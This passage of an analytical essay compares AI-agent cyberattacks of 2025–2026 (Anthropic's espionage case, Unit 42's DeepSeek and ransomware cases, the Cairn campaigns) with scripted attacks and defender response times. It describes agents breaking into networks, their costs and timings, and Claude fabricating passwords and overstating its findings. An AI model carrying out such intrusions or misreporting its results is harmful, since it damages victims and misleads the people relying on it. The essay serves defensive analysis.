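| Stage | Agent's time | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

These times are long for software, but the operator is needed for very little of them. Someone who spends two minutes on each hour of agent work could supervise 30 agents at once, and someone who spends ten minutes on every four hours could supervise 24. Either would be roughly enough for one person to cover the whole target list, so the gain is mostly in how much work each person can get done. Anthropic does not say how long a complete intrusion took, though some of the agent's work spanned several days.

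The campaign's best-known speed figure was wrong at first. When Anthropic announced the case on 13 November 2025, it wrote that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". It corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", according to a note at the foot of the announcement. The corrected rate is about a thousand times slower. At three requests a second, for example, 5,000 requests would take almost half an hour. The original figure would have matched the rate of a single computer infected with Slammer, which typically sent 4,000 packets a second.

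Anthropic says human hackers could not match even the corrected rate. That is true of people typing commands, but an ordinary scanner easily exceeds it, and the agents in this campaign relied on ordinary scanners and password crackers.

Claude also made things up, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which must have taken up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic does not estimate how much, and gives no cost for the campaign. It says that Claude inspected the targets' systems in a fraction of the time a team of human hackers would have needed, but no such team did the work for comparison.

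*Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that Anthropic detected the attack, attributed it and wrote it up by itself, with no outside corroboration. This is a serious weakness, because Anthropic names no victims and lists no network addresses or files that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic also sells the model, and its report ends by advising security teams to try AI for defence. But a company inventing an advertisement would probably have left out the model's fabricated findings and the low success rate.

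### An agent that breached nothing

In July 2026, Unit 42 described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who sent orders over Telegram to an agent that used the DeepSeek model. In response to one order, the agent shared the attacker's entire home folder on the internet instead of a separate folder, which exposed logs, scripts and target lists. These files gave Unit 42 unusually direct evidence, although the attacker had already deleted one list of further targets.

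The log of a session on 7 May shows the agent choosing its own targets. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the initial task. The agent started with a published flaw in a program for building AI applications, found 84 copies of the program online and identified one that seemed vulnerable. The attack failed because of that copy's settings. The agent then dropped the other copies as not worth the effort, compared ten kinds of software and switched to n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks.

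A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 copies of n8n in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It could not break into any of them, because the attack needed a publicly accessible web form. It then scanned more than 50 others and found no such form, and the recovered log ends there.

Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets in the whole campaign, including those the attacker went after by hand, so the number of attempts the agent made is unknown. None of the agent's attempts succeeded. Unit 42 does not report a cost or a total running time.

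All the confirmed harm came from the attacker's conventional work, which combined custom scanning scripts with manual exploitation. This work gave the attacker data from three organisations and the ability to run commands on 11 other systems. The attacker also tried to take over nine web servers and three remote-access gateways, without confirmed success.

Unit 42 nevertheless credits the agent with "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". That is hard to reconcile with the log. At five minutes each, a person could check the version numbers of 40 servers in under three and a half hours, and a scanner could do it in seconds. Examining all 25,209 copies at one a minute would take a person 420 hours, but the agent did not examine them; the search engine had already indexed them.

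The agent did save time by giving up on one flaw, reading about others and picking a replacement. A script can't do that unless its author has planned for it, and a person might need several hours.

This case is unusually useful because the attacker used agents and conventional tools in the same campaign. The attacker breached 14 systems or organisations with conventional tools and none with agents. It was not a controlled test, because the attacker exploited different flaws with each method and put more effort into some of the manual targets, returning to one government body in Malaysia over several days. Unit 42 also says the agent failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. But a good attacker picks flaws that work against the settings people actually use, and the agent twice failed to do so.

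### Ten hours against an estimated two weeks

The quickest of the four cases is a ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated for the victim. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) report that the attacker's agents took less than ten hours to enter the company's network through a public entry point, search its program code for stored passwords, and use what they found to gain full administrative control and the keys to its cloud services.

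Several agents worked in parallel and passed information to one another in text files. According to Unit 42, they used more than 50 known techniques and needed no previously unknown flaw. An attempt to plant a backdoor failed because the company's controls blocked unapproved code changes. The attacker also had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the company's security.

Unit 42 estimates that people would normally take around two weeks to do the same work, but does not explain how it arrived at that figure. This is probably the intrusion that Sam Rubin described to reporters in the summer. His estimate of ten days equals two weeks if he meant working days, so the two estimates may be the same. By that count, the agents were about eight times as fast as people. Unit 42 also compares the impact to that of several teams of professional testers, so the agents may have saved more labour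 than time.

The ten hours start at the break-in, so they exclude the time the attacker spent preparing the agents and choosing a victim. A person also set the objectives and made the important decisions, although Unit 42 writes that the AI breached the network "autonomously". The attacker described the AI tools during extortion negotiations and had reason to exaggerate. But the investigators found independent evidence of AI use, including parallel calls to several leading models and scripts that looked AI-written.

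The case also doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. Companies call in investigators after an attack has worked, so the attacker could have failed against many other companies. Unit 42 doesn't report what the attack cost, and the victim paid part of that cost because the attacker took over the company's AI services for later use.

### A hundred websites at about a day each

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the web for unlocked control panels for Cairn, free software that coordinates AI agents as they work towards a goal. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that were probably in criminal use. Fagerland linked 14 of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, to a single Chinese-speaking group or person.

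Reuters independently reviewed the records and identified the victims, in a report carried by Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The agents started on 25 September and by mid-October had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. They succeeded at more than 100 companies, and a successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

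Agents that each need a day can still get through a lot of websites. In about 21 days they tried some 57 sites a day and broke into one roughly every five hours. If the failed attempts also lasted 23 hours, the number running at any moment was about

1,200 × 23 ÷ (21 × 24) ≈ 55

One hacker working by hand could not keep 55 intrusions going. Ordinary automation also helped. Fagerland believes a largely automatic process fed targets to the agents. According to the instructions for a typical task, a browser-control program had already checked that the shops were real and accepted orders.

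The estimated cost of $50 per success is less certain than the number of victims. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge estimated an average of $5 per project and a success rate of about 10 per cent, without having seen how many tokens the agents used. The hacker appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code. At the prices in AISI's tests, $5 buys around 420 million DeepSeek V4-Pro tokens but fewer than 6 million from the older Claude models. NorForge's estimate is therefore plausible if the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, but it leaves out the servers and the hacker's time.

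Even at several times that price, human attackers could hardly compete. Lin and colleagues assumed a rate of $60 an hour for a professional tester, so $50 pays for 50 minutes. The agents tried about 12 sites for every one they breached, which would leave a person about four minutes for each site. Criminals may work for less than $60 an hour, but not for so little that they could match the agents.

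The breaches were also smaller than the one in the ransomware case. Most of the agents' targets were websites, and breaking into a website gives an attacker far less than control of a company's network. The home appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the hackers had reached a separate site with product support information. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that they had accessed sensitive data, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a site run by a supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data the hackers took overall. Fagerland confirmed some of the break-ins directly, but the evidence for many of the others is an agent's own report that it had met its goal, and the groups he studied defined success differently.

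Some of the agents' work impressed Fagerland. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported a way to run commands on the server. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, referring to amateurs who run other people's tools.

### The same attacks beside a script

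| Case | Targets tried | Breached | Time | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, reported by Anthropic | about 30 | a handful | 1–4 hours to exploit one weakness | not published | people, untimed |
| DeepSeek agent, reported by Unit 42 | unknown share of 460 | none | not published | not published | people, estimated |
| Ransomware, reported by Unit 42 | one known | one | under 10 hours | not published | people, estimated at two weeks |
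| Online shops, reported by Fagerland and Reuters | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 23 hours per success | about $50 per success | none |

None of these comparisons involves a scripted attack. For the online shops, Code Red makes a reasonable one, because it also broke into large numbers of web servers:

- Code Red: 359,104 machines ÷ 13 hours ≈ 27,600 per hour
- agents: 100 sites ÷ (21 × 24) hours ≈ 0.2 per hour

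The worm was about 140,000 times as fast as the agent. Neither a faster model nor a few hundred more copies of the agent would close that gap.

The agents did far better per target, succeeding at about one site in 12. Code Red picked addresses at random, and only about one in 12,000 belonged to a machine it infected (359,104 out of 4.3 billion). Part of the agents' advantage came from having a list of working online shops, and the rest came from being able to look for a different weakness at each shop.

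A closer comparison would run an ordinary scanner and a collection of published exploits against the same 1,200 shops. The scan might finish within hours, and the exploits would probably work on some of the hundred shops that the agents broke into. These tools would almost certainly have missed the control panel that Fagerland described, because nobody could have scripted that route beforehand. How much the agents added depends on how many of the other victims had such unusual weaknesses.

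The DeepSeek attacker's record suggests that a person with scripts can still do better than an agent when a well-chosen flaw is available. But that attacker had to find the flaw and refine the exploit, whereas an agent needs only a target's name and a goal. The hacker who attacked the online shops had no single flaw that worked on all of them.

### Are AI-driven attacks still rare?

Hutchins wrote on MalwareTech on 3 September 2026 that "AI-automated attacks are still extremely rare". Hutchins is principal threat researcher at Expel, a security company (Scholes, 2026, *AI malware*), so he has access to evidence from real attacks. But like the vendors he criticises, his employer sells security services.

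The flyingpenguin blog agrees with Hutchins's advice on defence but objects that readers can't inspect his evidence any more than they can inspect a vendor's data. It also points to a case he left out, in which an amateur in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex. The research group OALABS published the session logs in June. In July, an autonomous agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August, the Israeli company Gambit Security described Russian-speaking extortionists who had used an AI programming tool to get into seven organisations, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal. Given these attacks, Hutchins's description "extremely rare" was already questionable when he wrote it.

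Much more evidence has appeared since. In September, Gambit described an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. NorForge's findings followed on 19 October. That same week, the founder of OpenCode, a programming platform, said that an autonomous AI had been attacking its systems for 48 hours without a break. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of OpenCode's users.

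Spies also use agents. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes a campaign that used both agents and custom-made malware.

*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) summarises Unit 42's account of 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor companies, defence bodies and human rights groups. The attackers used the framework, Cairn, often giving it little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. They gained access to, or took data from, ten of the organisations. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours, so an average would be little help in predicting how long the next one might take.

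Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran all 25, probably to gather intelligence for China. The attackers tried a stronger model when a cheaper one had failed against a target, and someone had collected shared passwords for at least one company beforehand. Most of the weaknesses were familiar, such as poor passwords and old flaws that the owners had not fixed. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of targets that attackers could cover but not the complexity of the attacks. Hutchins describes the methods similarly but says that attackers seldom use AI to carry them out.

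Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports further campaigns in which agents used standard tools to break into several kinds of system. The FBI's November and December alerts also concern criminal use of agents.

Gambit's September case, the online shops and the Cairn espionage campaign add up to about 135 breached organisations, all reported within roughly three months of the essay. The total could be slightly lower because some reports may describe the same attackers. Gambit's and NorForge's cases both involved online sellers and Cairn.

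Whether that still counts as rare depends on what it is compared with. The 1,200 attacked shops are a tiny number compared with the automated hacking attempts that reach any web server every day. Intrusions that people carry out by hand are a better comparison, but none of these sources counts how many took place over the same months, so nobody can calculate the share that agents carried out.

Industry statistics don't show how fast agents have been either. IBM (2026) reports that AI-driven attacks rose by 56 per cent from its previous annual report. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" increased by 89 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Both figures are growth rates, so they don't show how common these attacks are. A rise from 1 per cent of attacks to 1.9 per cent would be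 an increase of 90 per cent. An attacker who uses AI only to write convincing emails might also count as AI-enabled. The CSIS paper concludes that AI has mainly made existing methods faster, cheaper and more widely available.

The published cases are also a skewed sample. Fagerland could watch only hackers who had left their panels open, and he assumes that state-backed groups know how to lock theirs. Unit 42 learned of the DeepSeek agent because the agent made a mistake. More careful attackers may be doing the same things unnoticed. However, Hutchins points out that any attack involving AI makes the news while ordinary attacks do not, and that vendors compete to publish the AI cases. PromptLock, which the technology press called the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

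The number of attackers may have grown much less than the number of victims. Most of the panels that Fagerland found belonged to one group, and one small team was probably behind all 25 operations that Unit 42 reported. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* traces seven incidents to three actors. So Hutchins could still be right that most criminals have not adopted AI, even though the few who have can now attack over a thousand sites in a month.

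His explanation for the slow uptake now looks weaker. He argued that criminals choose whatever is cheap and good enough, and judged the cost of AI by Mythos Preview's attempts on AISI's simulated network. The flyingpenguin blog objected that only about forty approved organisations could use the model, so its price was irrelevant to criminals. The agents that attacked the online shops ran partly on a much cheaper model that anyone can use. If $50 per success is even roughly right, cost is no longer much of a reason for criminals to avoid using AI to break into websites. No one has published the cost of a real attack by agents on a whole company network.

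## Are attackers getting faster, and is AI the cause?

Criminals who broke into company networks in 2021 took an average of 98 minutes to get from the first computer to a second one, or to an account with more privileges. By 2025, the average was 29 minutes. These figures come from CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors its customers' computers. It presents the 2025 average as a sign that AI is "accelerating the adversary" (CrowdStrike, 2026). However, the average had already dropped to 48 minutes in 2024, before Anthropic detected the first reported campaign run largely by AI agents in September 2025.

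### How CrowdStrike gets its average

The interval is called breakout time. CrowdStrike's annual reports give these averages:

| Year | Average breakout time | Change in minutes | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14 | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −22 | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −14 | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −19 | −40% |

The last change, from 48 minutes to 29, is the "65% increase in speed" reported in TechRadar's *crowdstrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*, since 48 ÷ 29 is about 1.65.

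The average covers only criminal break-ins that CrowdStrike knows about, and excludes state-backed spies. It also leaves out intruders who never got beyond the first computer, so it can fall even if no one attacks faster. For example, four intruders who take 10, 20, 60 and 100 minutes average 47.5. If defenders start stopping anyone still on the first computer after 90 minutes, the slowest intruder is no longer counted and the average drops to 30, almost the same as the real fall from 2024 to 2025. This example is hypothetical, but CrowdStrike's averages alone are not enough to rule out this explanation.

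The start of an intrusion can also be hard to date. If one gang breaks in and sells the access to another a week later, the breakout time could be a week or a few minutes, depending on whose arrival counts as the first foothold.

The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds. An agent that needs 20 seconds for each action would have finished only one in that time, so a prepared script or a stolen password that worked immediately is a more likely explanation. A model could still have helped write the script beforehand.

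### Time to exploit

Many intrusions begin with a software flaw. Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. Mandiant, Google's incident investigation business, counts from the release of the patch instead, so the time is negative if the flaw was first exploited before then.

Mandiant's average time from a patch's release to exploitation of the vulnerability was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant later put it at 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and at 5 days for 2023. The latest figure is minus seven days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*.

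A negative average doesn't mean that attackers usually strike before the patch. Suppose that in one year they exploit seven flaws 10 days after the patch and three flaws 40 days before it:

(7 × 10 − 3 × 40) ÷ 10 = −5 days

If the next year's ten flaws include four of the early kind instead of three, the average falls to minus 10 days, even though nobody has become faster at turning a published flaw into an attack. The average also falls if investigators get better at finding old, previously missed attacks.

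Spies carry out many of the early attacks. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes espionage groups that target routers and remote-access devices, which usually can't run EDR software. Both kinds of attacker can also exploit the same flaw. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025 before the patch, and three more did so afterwards. A measure based on the first attack gives this flaw a negative value and excludes the three later groups.

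An independent series also shows a fall. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures how long a flaw takes to enter the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cyber agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in the latest year, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws take months to be listed. These figures can't become negative, as Mandiant's can, and they include the time CISA takes to confirm an attack and list the flaw.

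Attackers are also exploiting more flaws. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, compared with 71 in 2024 and 7 in 2022. The 2022 figure is so low that some of the growth probably comes from better recording. But the count had already risen tenfold by 2024, before agents could do much of this work.

Not every measure shows attackers getting faster. In the investigations Mandiant (2026) carried out in 2025, the median time intruders went undetected increased, as spies and malicious insiders tried to stay hidden longer.

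All of these reports appeared in 2026 but describe 2025 or earlier. The agent campaigns of autumn 2026 are not in any of them.

### Did the trend start before AI?

Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that CrowdStrike's own graph shows breakout times falling steadily for years before language models were widely available, and that the company has offered little evidence that AI kept them falling. He writes that its report names a handful of attackers who used AI and cites the 89 per cent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" groups, but doesn't connect either to the average breakout time. He adds that his advice to defenders would be the same even if AI were the cause.

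The graph supports him less than he suggests. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so only the fall from 98 to 84 minutes happened before it. If breakout times had kept falling by 14 minutes a year, the 2025 average would have been 42 minutes, or 53 if they had kept falling by 14 per cent a year. It was actually 29, so the decline sped up after 2022, especially in percentage terms. A trend based on two years is too weak to show what would have happened without AI, so it can't rule out AI's involvement.

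Mandiant's series supports Hutchins's argument more strongly because it starts in 2018. Time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to 32 by the time ChatGPT appeared. It fell further to 5 days in 2023, when language models could help a programmer but were poor at running an attack by themselves. Even in spring 2024, Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent usually failed without a description of the flaw.

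CrowdStrike's case that AI is the cause is strongest for 2025, when models improved quickly and breakout time had its largest percentage fall. TechRadar summarises the claim as AI helping intruders to steal passwords, avoid detection and take data more quickly. This is plausible, because a criminal who gets stuck on an unfamiliar system can ask a chatbot for the right command instead of searching for it. The victim's logs would record only the command, so investigators could miss some of AI's effect, which weakens Hutchins's argument from the lack of evidence.

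Timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the fall, however, and the number of attackers who would have needed its help is large. Let *p* be the share of the 2025 intrusions in which AI helped, and *b* the average breakout time in those. If the others still took 48 minutes, as in 2024, then

(1 − p) × 48 + p × b = 29, so p = 19 ÷ (48 − b)

If AI cut breakout time to 10 minutes, half of all intrusions would have to have used it to explain the fall in average breakout time. Even if AI made breakout instantaneous, the share would have to be 40 per cent. A smaller share would be enough if AI mainly helped the slowest intruders, who raise the average most. CrowdStrike's growth figure does not show what share of groups used AI. If it was well below 40 per cent, something else must explain much of the fall.

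### What else could have made attackers faster

One possible cause of the speed-up is the trade in access to hacked networks. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who steal data or demand a ransom. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), Mandiant found that the time between the break-in and this hand-off had shrunk from hours to 22 seconds. That is too short to advertise the access, find a buyer and agree a price, so the two groups must have arranged the hand-off in advance, probably with software that connects the second group automatically.

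Stolen passwords also save attackers time. An intruder who logs in as an administrator doesn't need to look for a more powerful account. Criminals can buy such logins, and Rapid7 lists "industrialized access markets" alongside automation and AI as reasons for the shorter times, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Better tools are another possible cause. Hutchins describes a market in which criminals rent malware, phishing services and even programmers, and he thinks this is usually cheaper and more effective than building something with AI. If one programmer makes a rented tool faster, every customer gets the improvement. Help Net Security reports that Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack toolkit that criminals often misuse, made up more than a quarter of the malware families in Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and only 2 per cent in 2025. This doesn't show that the replacements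 are faster, but it does show that the use of AI wasn't the only difference between the intrusions of 2021 and 2025.

This explanation fits slightly awkwardly with Hutchins's view that criminals succeed too often to bother automating the manual stage of an intrusion, because that stage became more than three times as fast in four years. Either some criminals saw a reason to invest in speed, or they became faster as a side effect of buying better access and tools.

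### Two races, five years apart

Log4Shell and PHP2Shell show how quickly attackers reacted to major flaws before and after language models. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in logging software, affected a huge number of systems. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites.

| | Log4Shell | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| First known attempt | 1 December 2021 | 17 October 2026 |
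| Public disclosure | 10 December | 21 October |
| Attempts surge | within a day | within 45 minutes |
| Mirai operators join | by 11 December | by 23 October |
| Mass exploitation | within days | none by 30 October |

In both cases, attacks began before public disclosure. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, reported in 2021 that its records contained an attempt to use Log4Shell from nine days before disclosure. According to a statement reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon found an attempt to use PHP2Shell on one of its decoy servers four days before disclosure. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. On the morning of 21 October, several apparently separate attackers tried to use the flaws in the hours before the patch came out at 14:00 UTC.

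Attempts rose very quickly after the patch. Cloudflare had logged thousands in the ten hours before disclosure. Prince said on X that it logged tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the following day. Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The early records of Log4Shell are mostly daily, so they can't show whether its first 45 minutes were slower.

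Attackers took much longer to succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, said on 22 October that officials had been "expecting a much faster track of the attackers". Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that operators of Mirai botnets, which descend from the 2016 worm, had joined the attacks by 23 October, but that nobody had confirmed a break-in. In 2021, the Chinese research group 360 Netlab found Mirai spreading through the Log4Shell vulnerability a day after its disclosure.

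The first solid proof that PHP2Shell worked in attacks, dated 24 October, came from decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* explains that he recorded 35 successful attacks, but that his setup made success more likely. By 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Unit 42 had meanwhile withdrawn a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency, because it couldn't confirm how they had got in.

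The security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (Dream Research, 2026) describes the most serious case, an apparently Chinese campaign that took full control of 25 servers in four countries. The attackers had installed Claude Code and an AI-based attack tool, which suggests that they used AI but doesn't show how much time it saved them. Dream itself sells an AI security product.

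PHP2Shell also shows how much the choice of measure matters. If the 17 October attempt counts, the time to exploit was minus four days. By Rapid7's method it was about a week, because CISA added the flaws to its catalogue in the last week of October.

This doesn't mean that AI slowed attackers down, because PHP2Shell was much harder to exploit than Log4Shell. According to an explanation that Tsai links to, an attack on PHP2Shell depends on the server's state at that moment, which other visitors' requests keep changing on a busy website. Defenders also had a head start, because the researchers had privately warned the PHP Foundation months earlier and the largest web hosts received fixes before the public did. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) credits this secrecy with protecting many servers.

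The two races show that easy access to capable models isn't enough to make mass exploitation fast. In October 2026, attackers could use far better models than a year earlier, and SC Media UK quotes a researcher describing an industry "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". Even so, the difficulty of exploiting the flaw affected the speed of mass exploitation more than access to models did.

AI made a clearer difference at an earlier stage, when researchers were trying to show that known bugs could be exploited. Researchers had found the PHP bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with the help of AI, according to Whittaker. Neither Mandiant's figures nor Rapid7's include the time between finding a bug and proving that it is dangerous, which was about two years here. If AI helps people exploit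 many more old bugs, attackers will have more openings even if they take as long as before to use each one.

### Data that could separate AI from the older trend

Security companies probably already hold some of the data needed to settle whether AI is making attackers faster. EDR software records the time of each command, and the gaps between commands are a clue to who or what is choosing them. A script leaves gaps of a fraction of a second, an agent usually at least a few seconds, and a person the time it takes to read the last result and type. Attackers could disguise the pattern by adding pauses, and the gaps would not show whether a model had written a script in advance. Still, CrowdStrike could sort its 2025 intrusions by these gaps and publish the median breakout time for each group, along with the number of intruders it stopped before breakout.

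A comparison of the same attackers over time would be stronger. Suppose that groups that took up AI went from 50 minutes to 20, while similar groups that didn't went from 46 to 34:

(50 − 20) − (46 − 34) = 18 minutes

The 12-minute fall among the groups without AI would be an estimate of the older trend, and the other 18 minutes would be AI's apparent effect. That estimate could still mislead if the groups that adopted AI first were also the first to buy better access. Comparing only intrusions that began the same way, for example with a stolen password, would reduce that problem.

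Mandiant could report time to exploit separately for flaws attacked before the patch and flaws attacked afterwards, because a single average mixes two possible effects of AI. AI might increase the number of flaws attacked before the patch by helping attackers find them, and it might shorten the delay for the rest by helping attackers turn a published description into an exploit.

AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly when they close an attacker's account, which is evidence that security vendors lack. If investigators could match that account to a group they were already tracking, they could check whether the group's intrusions slowed down afterwards. The effect might last only a few days, because attackers can switch to an open-weight model. But a slowdown that began when the account closed would be hard to explain if the group's speed came from stolen passwords or better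 scripts.

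## How fast is defence by rules and scripts?

At 03:44 on 10 November 2021, software at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois, raised an alert about a server that an intruder had broken into two minutes earlier. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11. In those three and a half hours, the intruder used the server to scan other networks and guess passwords, which set off about 1,100 alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the incident from the centre's logs in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*.

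A router automatically blocked the intruder's attempts to probe other machines at the centre. But no rule cut off the captured server, so it kept attacking until an analyst noticed.

### From event to alert

A conventional defence handles a suspicious event in a chain of steps. The computer records the event and sends the record to the SIEM, where a rule matches it and raises an alert. The alert joins a queue until an analyst triages it. Someone then decides what to do, and EDR or another tool carries out the containment. The total response time is the sum of the stages:

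T = log delivery + rule delay + queue + triage + decision + containment

The first two stages and the last are mostly machine time. The other three depend on people.

Cloud companies publish typical delays for the machine stages. The figures below come from Microsoft's documentation for its monitoring service and its SIEM, Sentinel, and from AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, which covers records of activity in Amazon's cloud.

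| Stage | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a Windows event from the computer | under 1 minute | Microsoft |
| Processing it on arrival | under 10 seconds | Microsoft |
| Delivering an activity log from Microsoft's cloud | 3–20 minutes | Microsoft |
| Delivering an activity log from Amazon's cloud | about 5 minutes, not guaranteed | AWS |
| Near-real-time rule | 2–3 minutes after delivery | Microsoft |
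| Ordinary rule that runs every 5 minutes | 5–10 minutes after the event | Microsoft |

The two delays for rules depend on how often a rule runs and how far behind real time it runs. Ordinary Sentinel rules run at intervals of five minutes to 14 days, according to Microsoft's *Create a scheduled analytics rule from scratch*. Each run is also five minutes behind, to give late logs time to arrive. A near-real-time rule runs every minute and is two minutes behind, but a customer can have no more than 50 of them.

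A rule can miss an event altogether if it leaves no margin for late logs. Microsoft gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes and covers the previous five, and a log that arrives two minutes late. The log isn't there yet on the first run, and the event is more than five minutes old by the second, so it never triggers an alert.

EDR avoids most of these delays because it detects suspicious behaviour on the computer itself. Even the slower route through the SIEM usually takes minutes, but the server in Illinois stayed online for more than three hours after the first alert.

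### Waiting for a person

An average investigation takes roughly 75 minutes, according to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by a company that sells AI for this work. No team could spend that long on every alert. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper from a security training organisation, considers a company that receives 4,500 alerts a day and gives each one ten minutes:

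4,500 × 10 minutes ÷ 8 hours ≈ 94 analysts

At 75 minutes each, the company would need about 700. The survey average presumably covers only properly investigated alerts. SANS reports that nearly half of all alerts get no investigation. TechSpective (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Ponemon Institute in which most SOCs missed more than half of their alerts. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, commissioned that survey.

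Queues form even when a team has enough staff on paper, because alerts arrive in bursts. For a single analyst, with alerts arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time, a standard result from queueing theory is

average wait = average handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the analyst's time that alerts take up. If each takes ten minutes on average, the wait is 10 minutes when the analyst is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80 per cent and 90 minutes at 90 per cent. Larger teams have shorter queues, and most SOCs try to deal with urgent alerts first, but that works only if the urgent ones are easy to recognise.

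Suppose an intruder lands on a laptop and immediately starts copying passwords. EDR detects this within seconds, and the company allows isolation only with a manager's approval. All the times in this example are invented:

| Stage | Time | Waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| EDR detects the theft | 5 seconds | software |
| The alert reaches the queue | 25 seconds | software |
| An analyst finishes two earlier alerts | 20 minutes | people |
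| The analyst triages this one | 10 minutes | people |
| A manager approves isolation | 15 minutes | people |
| EDR isolates the laptop | 30 seconds | software |
| **Total** | **46 minutes** | |

The average breakout in 2025 took 29 minutes, so a typical intruder would have reached another computer 17 minutes before containment at 46 minutes. Faster software would hardly help, since software accounts for only one of those minutes. An analyst who worked twice as fast would shorten both the queue and the triage, but the total would still be 31 minutes. If EDR isolated the laptop automatically, containment would take 35 seconds, which is fast enough to stop the average intruder but not the one who broke out in 27 seconds.

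Hutchins similarly argues on MalwareTech that if an organisation needs 30 minutes to act once the SOC has finished, the average attacker wins even if triage is instantaneous. He says the whole process can take days, and that ransomware often strikes after the SOC declares a serious incident but before the rest of the organisation starts to respond.

Survey answers suggest that many defenders would lose this race. Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, asked organisations how long they typically take from first detecting a confirmed threat to assessing or containing it:

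| Response time | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 8% | 3% |
| Minutes | 41% | 40% |
| Hours | 33% | 38% |
| A day or more | 13% | 13% |

At least half of the organisations in 2025 were therefore slower than the average breakout. Some that answered "minutes" may have been slower too, since the answer could mean 5 or 50. These are the respondents' own estimates, and only 62 per cent of them tracked their average response time. Crowley (2026) writes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that the measure SOCs report most often is the number of incidents they handle, and urges them to measure the time from detection to containment.

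Office hours add to the delay. The Illinois centre's SOC operates around the clock but has more staff during the day. Yang and colleagues found that more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

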